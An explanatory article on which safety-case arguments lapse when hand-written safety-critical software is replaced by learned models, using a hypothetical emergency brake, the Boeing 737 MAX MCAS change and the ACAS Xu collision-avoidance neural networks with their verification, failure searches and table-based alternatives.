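# Replacing hand-written software with learned models: which safety arguments stop holding

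## Safety arguments and what a change can do to them

Safety-critical software, such as the programs that adjust an aircraft's tail, apply a car's brakes or shut down a nuclear reactor, can injure or kill people if it fails. Engineers have traditionally written such software by hand, and before it enters service they have to show a regulator or a customer why it is safe enough, using reasoning and test results about particular components. Increasingly, they later replace one of those components with a machine-learned one, whose behaviour comes from data instead of written instructions. The reports about the old component stay on file, but only some of them still apply to the system in use.

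### The four parts of a safety case

Safety arguments are usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators, railway operators, defence contractors and carmakers all write them. British railway regulations of 1994 require whoever prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate", but do not prescribe a method.

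*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, divides a safety case into four parts. The requirements are the claims that have to hold, such as "the control system is safe". The evidence comes from testing, analysing and studying the system. The argument connects the evidence to the claims, usually by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by a test result or a calculation. The context is what the argument takes for granted, such as the operating limits or the list of hazards. The difference between claims and context is partly a matter of how they are labelled. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, define an assumption as a claim asserted without justification.

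A hypothetical emergency brake for a car is simple enough to show all four parts. A car at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate a, needs v²/2a to stop. The brake's program has a single rule, which is to apply the brakes when the radar distance to the obstacle ahead falls below v²/2a plus a fixed margin. If a is 8 metres per second squared and the margin is 5 metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 25 metres to stop, so the program applies the brakes when the distance falls below 30 metres.

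The claim is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The context is a dry road, a speed of at most 20 metres per second, brakes that reach full force within 0.2 seconds, and a radar that detects the obstacle early enough and errs by no more than 1 metre. The argument is arithmetic. When the radar reads 30 metres, the true distance is at least 29. The car covers at most 4 metres before the brakes reach full force and 25 after that, so it stops just in time. At lower speeds it stops with room to spare. Another claim covers the opposite hazard, in which the car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind runs into it.

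The team's evidence includes this proof, a reviewer's check that the code matches the formula, and tests of both outcomes of the comparison. It also includes track measurements of the brakes, the radar, the delay and the whole car, and an analysis of what happens if the radar sticks at its last reading. The team also has ten million kilometres of use without a failure to brake, and trials in which drivers learned when to expect the brake to act. A separate camera-based chime warns the driver of obstacles, and the team counts it as a second, independent safeguard.

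Context is the easiest part to overlook. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the same car with the same software hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. Kelly and McDermid give a subtler example from the railways. A buzzer sounds in the cab when a train passes a signal at danger, and the safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will respond. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers can get into the habit of cancelling it automatically. The safety argument then fails, even though the equipment hasn't changed since it was approved.

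### Tracing a change

Change-impact analysis means finding out which requirements, tests, claims and evidence a change affects, and what engineers must redo. Kelly and McDermid split it into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers recognise and record the change, express it as a challenge to particular elements of the safety case, and trace what depends on those elements. In the recovery phase, they choose and carry out a repair, which may be new evidence, a weaker claim, a narrower context or a change to the design. The repair is itself a change that can do damage elsewhere, so engineers must trace its effects too.

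Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One claim is that it responds within 5 seconds. Tests support this claim, as does a static analysis, which calculates from the program text that the worst case is 2.7 seconds. Then somebody discovers a flaw in the analysis tool, which casts doubt on the timing results, the 2.7-second claim and potentially the 5-second claim. The tests still support the 5-second claim by a comfortable margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool would probably be most effective. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate the 2.7-second claim and could leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

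A safety margin and different kinds of evidence for the same claim limited the damage here. A challenge to context tends to spread further, because every claim below the point where an assumption enters the argument inherits that assumption. If the assumption changes, all of those claims are in doubt.

This kind of tracing identifies only potential damage. An engineer still has to judge which of it is real, and Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for every judgement of "no impact", because so much depends on those judgements.

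Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, present an algorithm that traces the effects of a change and marks each element of a safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". Their example is a power sliding door that must not move when the car is doing more than 15 km/h. The door's controller checks the speed, and a redundant switch separately cuts power to the door above the limit. If engineers remove the switch, the algorithm marks the claims that mention it for revision. It also marks a claim about the controller for rechecking, even though the controller hasn't changed. The recheck is warranted because ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, allows engineers to build two sufficiently independent mechanisms to less demanding levels than a single one would need, and a controller that works alone no longer qualifies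 for that allowance.

Version numbers are a simpler aid. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each item of evidence a manifest that lists the inputs engineers used to produce it and the version of each. A program can then flag any evidence whose inputs have since changed. Engineers need such help. Kokaly and colleagues cite a study suggesting that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on change-impact assessment, and that they find it easier to work out how a change affects code than how it affects requirements, specifications and test cases.

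### Rule-based modules, learned modules and what a swap puts at risk

A rule-based module, such as the emergency brake, is a component whose behaviour people wrote explicitly as code, tables or formulas. A learned module is a component whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training program has fitted to data. A swap replaces a rule-based module with a learned one. An in-place update replaces a model with a new version behind the same interface, name or product, as when a carmaker retrains a network and ships it under the old file name.

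Both can leave behind lapsed arguments, safety arguments whose evidence is still on file but no longer supports its claim. The kinds of argument most exposed to a swap are these:

- Review against written requirements. A reviewer can hold a line of code against the requirement it implements, whereas no particular parameter of a learned module corresponds to a requirement.
- Structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code and decision logic the tests have exercised. It is informative where different behaviours run through different branches of the code, and many neural networks perform the same sequence of arithmetic on every input.
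- The local effect of a change. Engineers who edit one rule retest that rule and whatever depends on it, and keep the rest of their evidence; retraining can alter any output.
- Known failure modes. Engineers list the ways a component can break and the effect of each, but a learned module can also give a wrong answer when nothing has broken.
- Independence, the property that two safety mechanisms do not fail from the same cause at the same time. A new module can end it by sharing a sensor, or training data, with the mechanism that is supposed to back it up.
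- Operating history, a record of use without failure offered as evidence of safety. The record belongs to the component that was in service when it accumulated.
- Predictability to the human user. Drivers and pilots learn when a system acts and adjust to it, and a replacement may act at other moments.

Independence needs particular care because engineers often leave it unstated. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat propose recording it as a term of a "safety contract". In their template, a guarantee about the probability of one failure holds only while a second failure stays independent of every other event and its probability stays below a stated ceiling. Anyone who later changes the component can then see which condition the change breaks.

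### The emergency brake after a swap

Suppose customers complain because the team's radar rule fires for any sufficiently strong echo, including one from a steel plate lying flat in the road. The team trains a classifier to replace the rule. It takes the camera image, the speed and the radar distance, and returns either "brake" or "do not brake". The brakes, radar and wiring stay the same.

| Evidence for the old brake | After the swap |
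|---|---|
| Track measurements of the brakes on a dry road | Stands |
| Accuracy tests of the radar | Stands, as evidence about the radar |
| Measured delay of 0.2 seconds | Redo: the classifier may take longer to compute |
| Track tests of the whole car | Redo |
| Analysis of a radar stuck at its last reading | Redo: its effect on the classifier is unknown |
| Independence of brake and warning chime | Redo: both now use the camera |
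| Ten million kilometres of use | Start again from zero |
| Trials with drivers | Redo |
| Check of the code against the formula | No counterpart |
| Tests of both outcomes of the comparison | No counterpart |
| Proof that the car stops from every speed up to 20 m/s | No counterpart |

The entries without a counterpart matter most, and the marks that Kokaly and colleagues use have no obvious place for them. A "revise" mark suggests that a revised version exists, but here the team would have to find evidence of another kind. A car at 20 metres per second still needs 25 metres to stop, but the team no longer has a proof that the software's decision follows from that physics. The old proof covered every speed and distance in the stated range because the program computed the formula. A test of the classifier covers only the scenes in the test, so the team needs a statistical argument to extend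 the results to the road.

The coverage result can also mislead, though less seriously. Two tests were enough to exercise all the decision logic in the hand-written brake software. The program that runs the classifier may also contain only one comparison, at the end, where it turns a score into an answer, and two tests will exercise that too. Coverage is 100 per cent in both cases, but for the classifier this gives almost no information about when the car brakes.

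If failures occur at a constant average rate, then with 95 per cent confidence, an operating history of n kilometres without a failure supports a failure rate below roughly 3/n per kilometre. Ten million kilometres without a failure therefore support a rate below about three per ten million kilometres. Replacing the software with a learned model resets n to zero, so the old record supports no bound on the model's failure rate.

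The team could restore part of the safety argument by keeping the old rule and letting either the rule or the classifier trigger braking. The stopping proof then holds again, provided the rule still runs on time. But the car also brakes for steel plates again, which the swap was meant to prevent, and the classifier can add more false alarms. If the classifier can instead veto the rule, steel plates stop being a problem, but the stopping proof no longer holds. To benefit from the learned module, a team has to let it override the rule in some cases, and needs new safety evidence for those cases.

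None of this makes the new brake worse than the old one, and it may well be better. Bloomfield and colleagues use a distinction from informal logic between a "rebutting defeater", which is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an "undercutting defeater", which is a reason to doubt it. The swap introduces undercutting defeaters. No test has failed, but the team can no longer justify its claim with the evidence it has.

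### The Boeing 737 MAX

An argument can lapse in the same way in a system with no learned components. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX airliner from the earlier 737 NG, it fitted new engines and added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS was conventional software with a lookup table. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing designed it for certain manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that the stabilizer movement MCAS could command rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in a cycle of about ten seconds.

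Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. In both, erroneous data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing analysed failures for Revision C of the software requirements, when the lookup table held only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values and the aircraft entered service with Revision E, but Boeing never updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C.

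This was a deliberate decision. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical regime for MCAS and concluded that adding low speeds called for no revision. According to AVweb, an FAA spokesman gave much the same reason, saying that the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, it was a "no-impact" decision with a justification. But the justification was based on how critical each flight regime was, and did not account for the change in how far a false signal could drive the stabilizer.

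The assumption about pilots shows why that omission mattered. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the reasoning was that a pilot would respond to a false activation within 4 seconds, during which the stabilizer, at 0.27 degrees per second, would move only a little over 1 degree. The original limit stopped a single activation at 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot responded. Under the new limit, an activation could last a little over nine seconds, and only a prompt response would keep the movement near 1 degree. The argument now depended on an assumption that had hardly mattered before, although the wording of the assumption had not changed. The assumption also had little support. The 4-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the panel found no studies behind it.

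Boeing also considered several false activations no worse than one, because the crew would retrim the aircraft after each. With the larger authority of 2.5 degrees, two uncorrected activations were enough to drive the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. The simulator trials used to set the hazard rating had tested stabilizer movements of only 0.6 degrees.

Other parts of the safety case had stopped holding for reasons that recur with learned modules. Boeing's analysis of combined failures considered only a worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one was lost and the other was wrong. Since that combination already counted as catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and so never examined what a single faulty sensor could now do. It also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a faulty sensor, without formally validating them.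 Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker. The panel considered the differences between the two versions important, so the tanker's service record is weak evidence for the airliner.

Official accounts differ somewhat on how much Boeing reassessed. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation later described a hazard assessment that Boeing revised in 2016, after the increase in authority. In it, Boeing rated a false activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing kept the 4-second assumption and did not submit the document to the FAA. Both accounts can be true if the reassessment stayed inside the company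 and never reached the system safety assessment. Either way, the engineers who had to judge the safety case were working from an old description. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not (AIN, 2020).

The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The relevant rule requires a manufacturer to reassess the areas it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the manufacturer and regulator judge what a change affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found this approach effective for discrete changes but inadequate for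 cumulative effects and interactions between systems.

The repair took more than 22 months and over 60,000 hours of FAA work. According to FAA (2020), Boeing rebuilt the safety argument mostly by changing the design. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts once per high-angle event, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, so the argument no longer relies on the 4-second assumption. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the safety analysis as a whole, they found that safety had also depended on a timely pilot response to an extremely remote failure of the flight control computers, and Boeing added a monitor to catch that failure.

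### Code changes and behaviour changes

An engineer who compared Revision C with Revision D could see from the low-speed entries in the MCAS table that the software would now act at low speeds, and by how much. People made mistakes later, when working out what the change meant for the pilots and the hazard rating. With a learned module, the difficulty begins earlier, because comparing two versions no longer shows where their behaviour differs.

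Suppose the team with the emergency brake had kept its rule and raised the margin from 5 metres to 6. The effect of this one-character edit is known exactly. The new brake differs from the old one only when the measured distance is between v²/2a + 5 and v²/2a + 6, where the new one brakes and the old one does not. The evidence that the car stops in time still holds without new tests, because the car now brakes earlier. Only the claim about needless braking has to be checked again. A one-character edit to hand-written code can also have a large effect. Changing "less than" to "greater than" reverses the brake, but a reviewer can see that by reading the line.

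Suppose the team retrains the classifier with a few thousand extra pictures taken at night. The program text is identical, so comparing the code does not show how the classifier's behavior has changed. Comparing the parameter files does not show this either, because nearly every number may differ, and two networks with quite different parameters can give the same answers almost everywhere. The team can run both versions on 10,000 stored scenes and count the disagreements. If there are ten, the team has some evidence that the versions rarely disagree on similar scenes, but it still does not know where they disagree elsewhere, or whether the night pictures have altered a decision in bright sun.

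This removes the usual basis for a "no-impact" decision. Any retraining could damage every claim that rests on the classifier's output. Unless a tool can narrow that set of claims, the engineer has to produce the evidence again or find a statistical reason for keeping it. An algorithm like that of Kokaly and colleagues would still be safe to use, because it would miss nothing, but it would tend to mark everything downstream of the model "recheck".

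A manifest of version numbers, of the kind Jaradat and Graydon propose, would flag the old test results if it listed the parameter file and the training data among their inputs, but would still count them as current if it listed only the source code. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name or version number, the customer's engineers may miss the first step of change-impact analysis, which is noticing that something has changed.

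## Aircraft collision avoidance: a lookup table replaced by neural networks

Researchers have made a swap like the one in the emergency brake in a real design for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. They replaced a very large table of numbers with a set of small neural networks. The networks were only a research prototype, but other researchers have been analyzing them since 2017, so there is unusually good evidence about how the swap affected the safety argument.

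### From written rules to a computed table

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Its current version, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and uses hand-written logic to tell the pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that TCAS II often raises false alarms, which add to the pilots' workload.

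For the intended successor, ACAS X, designers instead write a model of an encounter, which covers how aircraft move, how large the sensor errors are and how bad each outcome is. A computer then finds the best advisories by dynamic programming, which starts from the possible outcomes and works backwards in time. The score of an advisory in a given situation is its immediate penalty plus the average score of the situations it leads to, assuming the best advisories from then on. The computer stores these scores in a lookup table. In flight, the system looks up the entry nearest to the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

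Such a table still counts as a rule-based module, even though a computer filled it in, because anyone can read its behaviour entry by entry. Two safety arguments depend on this. The first is that the advice is the best possible for the designers' model, apart from errors due to the spacing of the entries. The second is that engineers can check every piece of advice the system can give, because all of it is in the table.

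The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also order turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its table for horizontal manoeuvres. An entry depends on seven quantities:

- the distance from the aircraft carrying the system (the "ownship") to the other aircraft (the "intruder")
- the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship
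- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", weak turns to the left and right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns to the left and right at 3 degrees per second. The grid has 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers.

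The dynamic programming originally produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Downsampling it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft. Julian and colleagues thought 120 megabytes would be acceptable for those computers. Modern hardware could easily hold the table, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The table was therefore replaced with neural networks to save memory, not to correct its advice.

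### Forty-five networks in place of the table

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to reproduce the scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, and the advisory it selected differed from the table's at 2.02 per cent of the grid points. Decision trees, the best conventional alternative they tried, differed at more than 6 per cent even at close to 100 megabytes. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer.

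They solved this by splitting the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. Only one network has to run for a given situation, so the set is about as fast as the table. All 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

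Small errors in the network's scores can change its advice, because in many situations the best and second-best advisories score almost the same. With the usual squared-error training objective, the large network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

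This fix interfered with the penalties that ACAS Xu uses to adjust the table's scores in flight. The penalties let designers tune the system without recomputing the table. One of them, for example, discourages the system from ending a strong turn too early. The new training objective had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the rest, so the penalties often no longer changed which advisory was chosen. The evidence that this tuning worked no longer held, although neither the penalties nor the code that applied them had changed. Julian and colleagues noticed the problem because simulated aircraft reversed their turns more often than expected, and they retrained the networks with the penalties taken into account.

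The overall comparison between the table and the networks also relied on simulation. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the table had 1.472 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. The first set of small networks had 1.846, about 25 per cent more. After two rounds of improvement, the networks had 1.451. That is about 20 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table over all 10 million encounters, too small a difference to show that the networks are safer. The networks also raised fewer alerts than the table, but they reversed a turn in 3.1 per cent of encounters, compared with 2.7 per cent for the table.

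The simulations could be rerun with the networks, and the final networks performed about as well as the table. The two arguments that depended on the table itself did not apply to the networks. The networks only approximate the solution of the designers' model, and they accept any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so checking them at the 120 million grid points leaves out everything in between. It is also hard to limit the effects of a change to particular situations. When Julian and colleagues tried to speed up the large network by removing its weakest connections, the advice changed in scattered places across the whole range of situations.

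### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to use mathematical proof in place of the exhaustive check that was lost with the lookup table. Their program takes a network and a property, such as that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and searches for an input that violates the property. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between the table's grid points.

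The difficulty comes from the network's 300 internal units, called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once each unit is assigned one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex starts by ignoring the link between each unit's input and output, finds numbers that satisfy all the other constraints, and then corrects the mismatched units one by one. It treats a unit's two cases separately only if that unit repeatedly needs correction. Katz and colleagues often found that doing this for about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

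*Reluplex* tested ten properties, with mixed results. The property about an intruder directly ahead held in all 42 networks tested. Another property requires the networks to give "clear of conflict" a good enough score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time and ran out of time on the other four. A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory under similar conditions, failed in 35 networks. The developers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The computations also used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the errors small, so the proofs are not completely certain.

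Each proof applies to one set of parameters. After retraining, the developers would have to run the verification program again or show that the new network stays close to the old one. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, show closeness for compressed networks. They join the old and new networks into one larger network that outputs the difference between their answers, then compute an upper bound on that difference. If one network satisfies a property by a margin larger than this bound, the other satisfies it too. More recently, *MUC-G4* (2025) covers re-verifying compressed networks and still uses the 45 networks as a test case, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) covers verifying convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

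All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a controller's output for one input and not what happens next. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, which concerns how the controller and the aircraft affect each other over time. Suppose a network alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second whenever an intruder was directly ahead. It would pass the test because it would never output "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. A turn can also be in the right direction but come too late.

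### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property. They counted a state as a collision if the aircraft were less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally and had lost vertical separation. Each encounter began with the aircraft beyond the range at which the system becomes active, 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles).

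The analysis assumes conditions that make collisions easier to avoid. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. None of these assumptions holds in real flights, so a proof of safety under them would be little evidence that the networks are safe in practice. A collision under the same assumptions would be strong evidence against the networks, because neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot could have caused it.

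To make an exhaustive search possible, Bak and Tran rounded the state of the encounter before passing it to the network. In the first attempt they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. With rounded inputs the networks behave like a lookup table again, and running them on a finite list of cases is enough. Bak and Tran then divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and searched backwards from each:

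1. Take one piece, together with the advisory in force just before the collision, and calculate every state the two aircraft could have been in one second earlier. The assumptions make the motion simple enough to reverse exactly.
2. Round those states and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which a network really would have issued that advisory. Five networks have to be tried, because the one in charge depends on the advisory before that.
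3. Repeat the first two steps from the states that remain.
4. If no states remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay the encounter from that start without any rounding. If the collision disappears, use a finer grid and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the replay confirmed that collisions also occurred with the original networks.

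In one encounter, the ownship flies at about 140 feet per second and the intruder at more than 1,100. The network outputs a turn command as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range.

Another case is more worrying. A slow ownship has already moved clear of the path of a fast intruder coming up from behind. For the first seven seconds the network's advice is "clear of conflict". The advice then changes to a right turn, and the ownship keeps turning right for almost a minute, until the intruder passes 254 feet away. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 feet away if the ownship had flown straight on. Collision avoidance systems are often judged by comparing how many collisions occur in simulation with and without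 the system, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing some collisions.

In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the ownship, where the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision.

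Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. That proves the rounded system safe in this range under the ideal assumptions. The proof does not cover the original networks, so an operator using it would have to install the rounding on the aircraft. The search found collisions again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, including one at 964 that the original networks could not avoid.

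The proved range is of little practical use because nearly all of it lies above the top speed in the ACAS Xu standard, which Christensen and colleagues give as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for one pair of lower speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, but a proof for two fixed speeds covers almost no real encounters.

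### Why simulation missed most of the collisions

Bak and Tran then tested whether ordinary simulation would have found these collisions. They generated random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million, the number Julian and colleagues used in their first evaluation. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with the aircraft closing vertically.

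The level batches found 17.07 unsafe paths on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The other batches found 0.07 on average, or about seven in all 150 million encounters. A team that ran only one of these other batches would have had about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collisions. By the 3/n rule for failure-free records, it could then have claimed fewer than two collisions per million encounters. That claim would have been correct, but the team would not have known that collisions could occur.

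Simulating random encounters also missed collisions at higher ownship speeds. In the level encounters, simulation found no collision with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. In the other encounters, the fastest ownship in a collision was flying at 343 feet per second in simulation and 964 in the backward search. An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that a moderately fast ownship was safe.

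These rates don't measure how often aircraft would collide in service. Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, and encounters between a very slow aircraft and a very fast one are presumably rarer in real traffic than in their sample.

### How much the swap was to blame

Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, so their result is not direct evidence about the system that aircraft carry. The operational ACAS Xu still uses tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

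Bak and Tran also did not run the original table through the same encounters, so we don't know how many of the collisions were new. Some may not have been caused by replacing the table. Where the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and still fails, the table might have failed too. The sudden switch when the angle jumps from one end of its scale to the other looks more like a fault of the network, because a table can hold the same scores at both ends.

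Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with operational tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where the table's advice was to turn. A high average can hide poor agreement in the situations that matter most, because the easy cases vastly outnumber the others. The comparison probably overstates the effect of replacing the table. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used hold about 450 million states in total, while the table that Julian and colleagues compressed holds 120 million, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing the networks with a table they were never trained to copy.

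Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables and found that four of them fail in at least one table. One of the four is the property about distant, slower intruders that Katz and colleagues had proved for 41 networks. The two tests differ slightly, because that property concerns a score and Boniol and colleagues could check only the final advice. Another property says that after a "weak left" advisory, with a large vertical separation, the next answer is either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The table satisfies it at every grid point, but Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network does not. In this case a proof about the table would not have carried over to the network, and the failures in the tables show that it is also unsafe to assume a proof about the network holds for the table.

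### Safety nets: keeping part of the table

One way to repair the argument is to keep the networks but fall back on the table wherever they might disagree with it. Damour and colleagues proposed this "safety net" for ACAS Xu in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues describe how it worked. The developers divide the range of inputs into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid. For each box, a verification program works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. If the program cannot show that all of them are consistent with the table, the developers store the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system uses the stored entry if the situation falls in one of these boxes, and otherwise runs the network.

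Damour and colleagues limited their study to aircraft at the same altitude flying at two fixed speeds, which gave 304,000 boxes. They used a fast, approximate verifier first, then Reluplex and another exact solver for the boxes it left undecided. The networks in the two best versions matched the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases, and the stored entries took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. Christensen and colleagues put the networks themselves at roughly 122 and 218 megabytes, which is surprisingly large given that the 45 networks of the earlier prototype fit into 3 megabytes.

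In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues published safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems. HCAS issues commands to turn and assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. VCAS issues commands to climb or descend. The team ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the answer was wrong, rather than proving agreement over whole boxes. The comparison in the last line of the table follows from the number of grid points.

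| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Memory for one byte per grid point, without networks | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

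Both totals would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes, and a desktop processor produces an answer in less than 50 millionths of a second. Christensen and colleagues describe the totals as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one, but they compare them with the 4 gigabytes needed for a full ACAS X table, and HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. Since these networks output only the chosen advisory, a plain list with one byte per grid point would do the same job in less memory than either safety net. Storing the corrections more compactly would bring VCAS down to an estimated 20 megabytes, which is less than the list would need. The more important test is the full ACAS Xu, for which Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and nobody has built a safety net on that scale.

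The method provides a strong safety argument. The grid contains every case the system will ever look up, so the network is meant to memorise its training examples, and developers don't have the usual worry that it will do badly on new ones. If the network is poor, the safety net has to be larger, but it is still correct.

The guarantee has two limits. First, Christensen and colleagues round each situation to the nearest point on a coarse grid before looking it up, with angles in HCAS 9 degrees apart. Damour and colleagues had proved agreement over continuous regions, which is a stronger result. Second, both methods guarantee only agreement with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net's will too. To claim that aircraft stay apart, engineers still need a closed-loop argument about the table.

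### Decision diagrams: compression without learning

In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues published an approach that uses binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a result. When two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This suits collision avoidance because similar situations usually call for the same advice.

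Boniol and colleagues wrote each grid point as 30 binary digits, using a code in which neighbouring values of a quantity differ by one digit. They built one diagram for each previous advisory and used a program to search for the best order in which to test the digits. For the table used after a "strong right" advisory, reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

Each diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 for each table, and all five diagrams together take about 12. This comparison slightly favors the diagrams, because the tables also contain the scores and the diagrams contain only the resulting advice. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without scores would need about 94 megabytes, which is still more than 30 times the size of a diagram. The 45 networks are even smaller, at about half a megabyte per table, but they don't reproduce the tables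 exactly.

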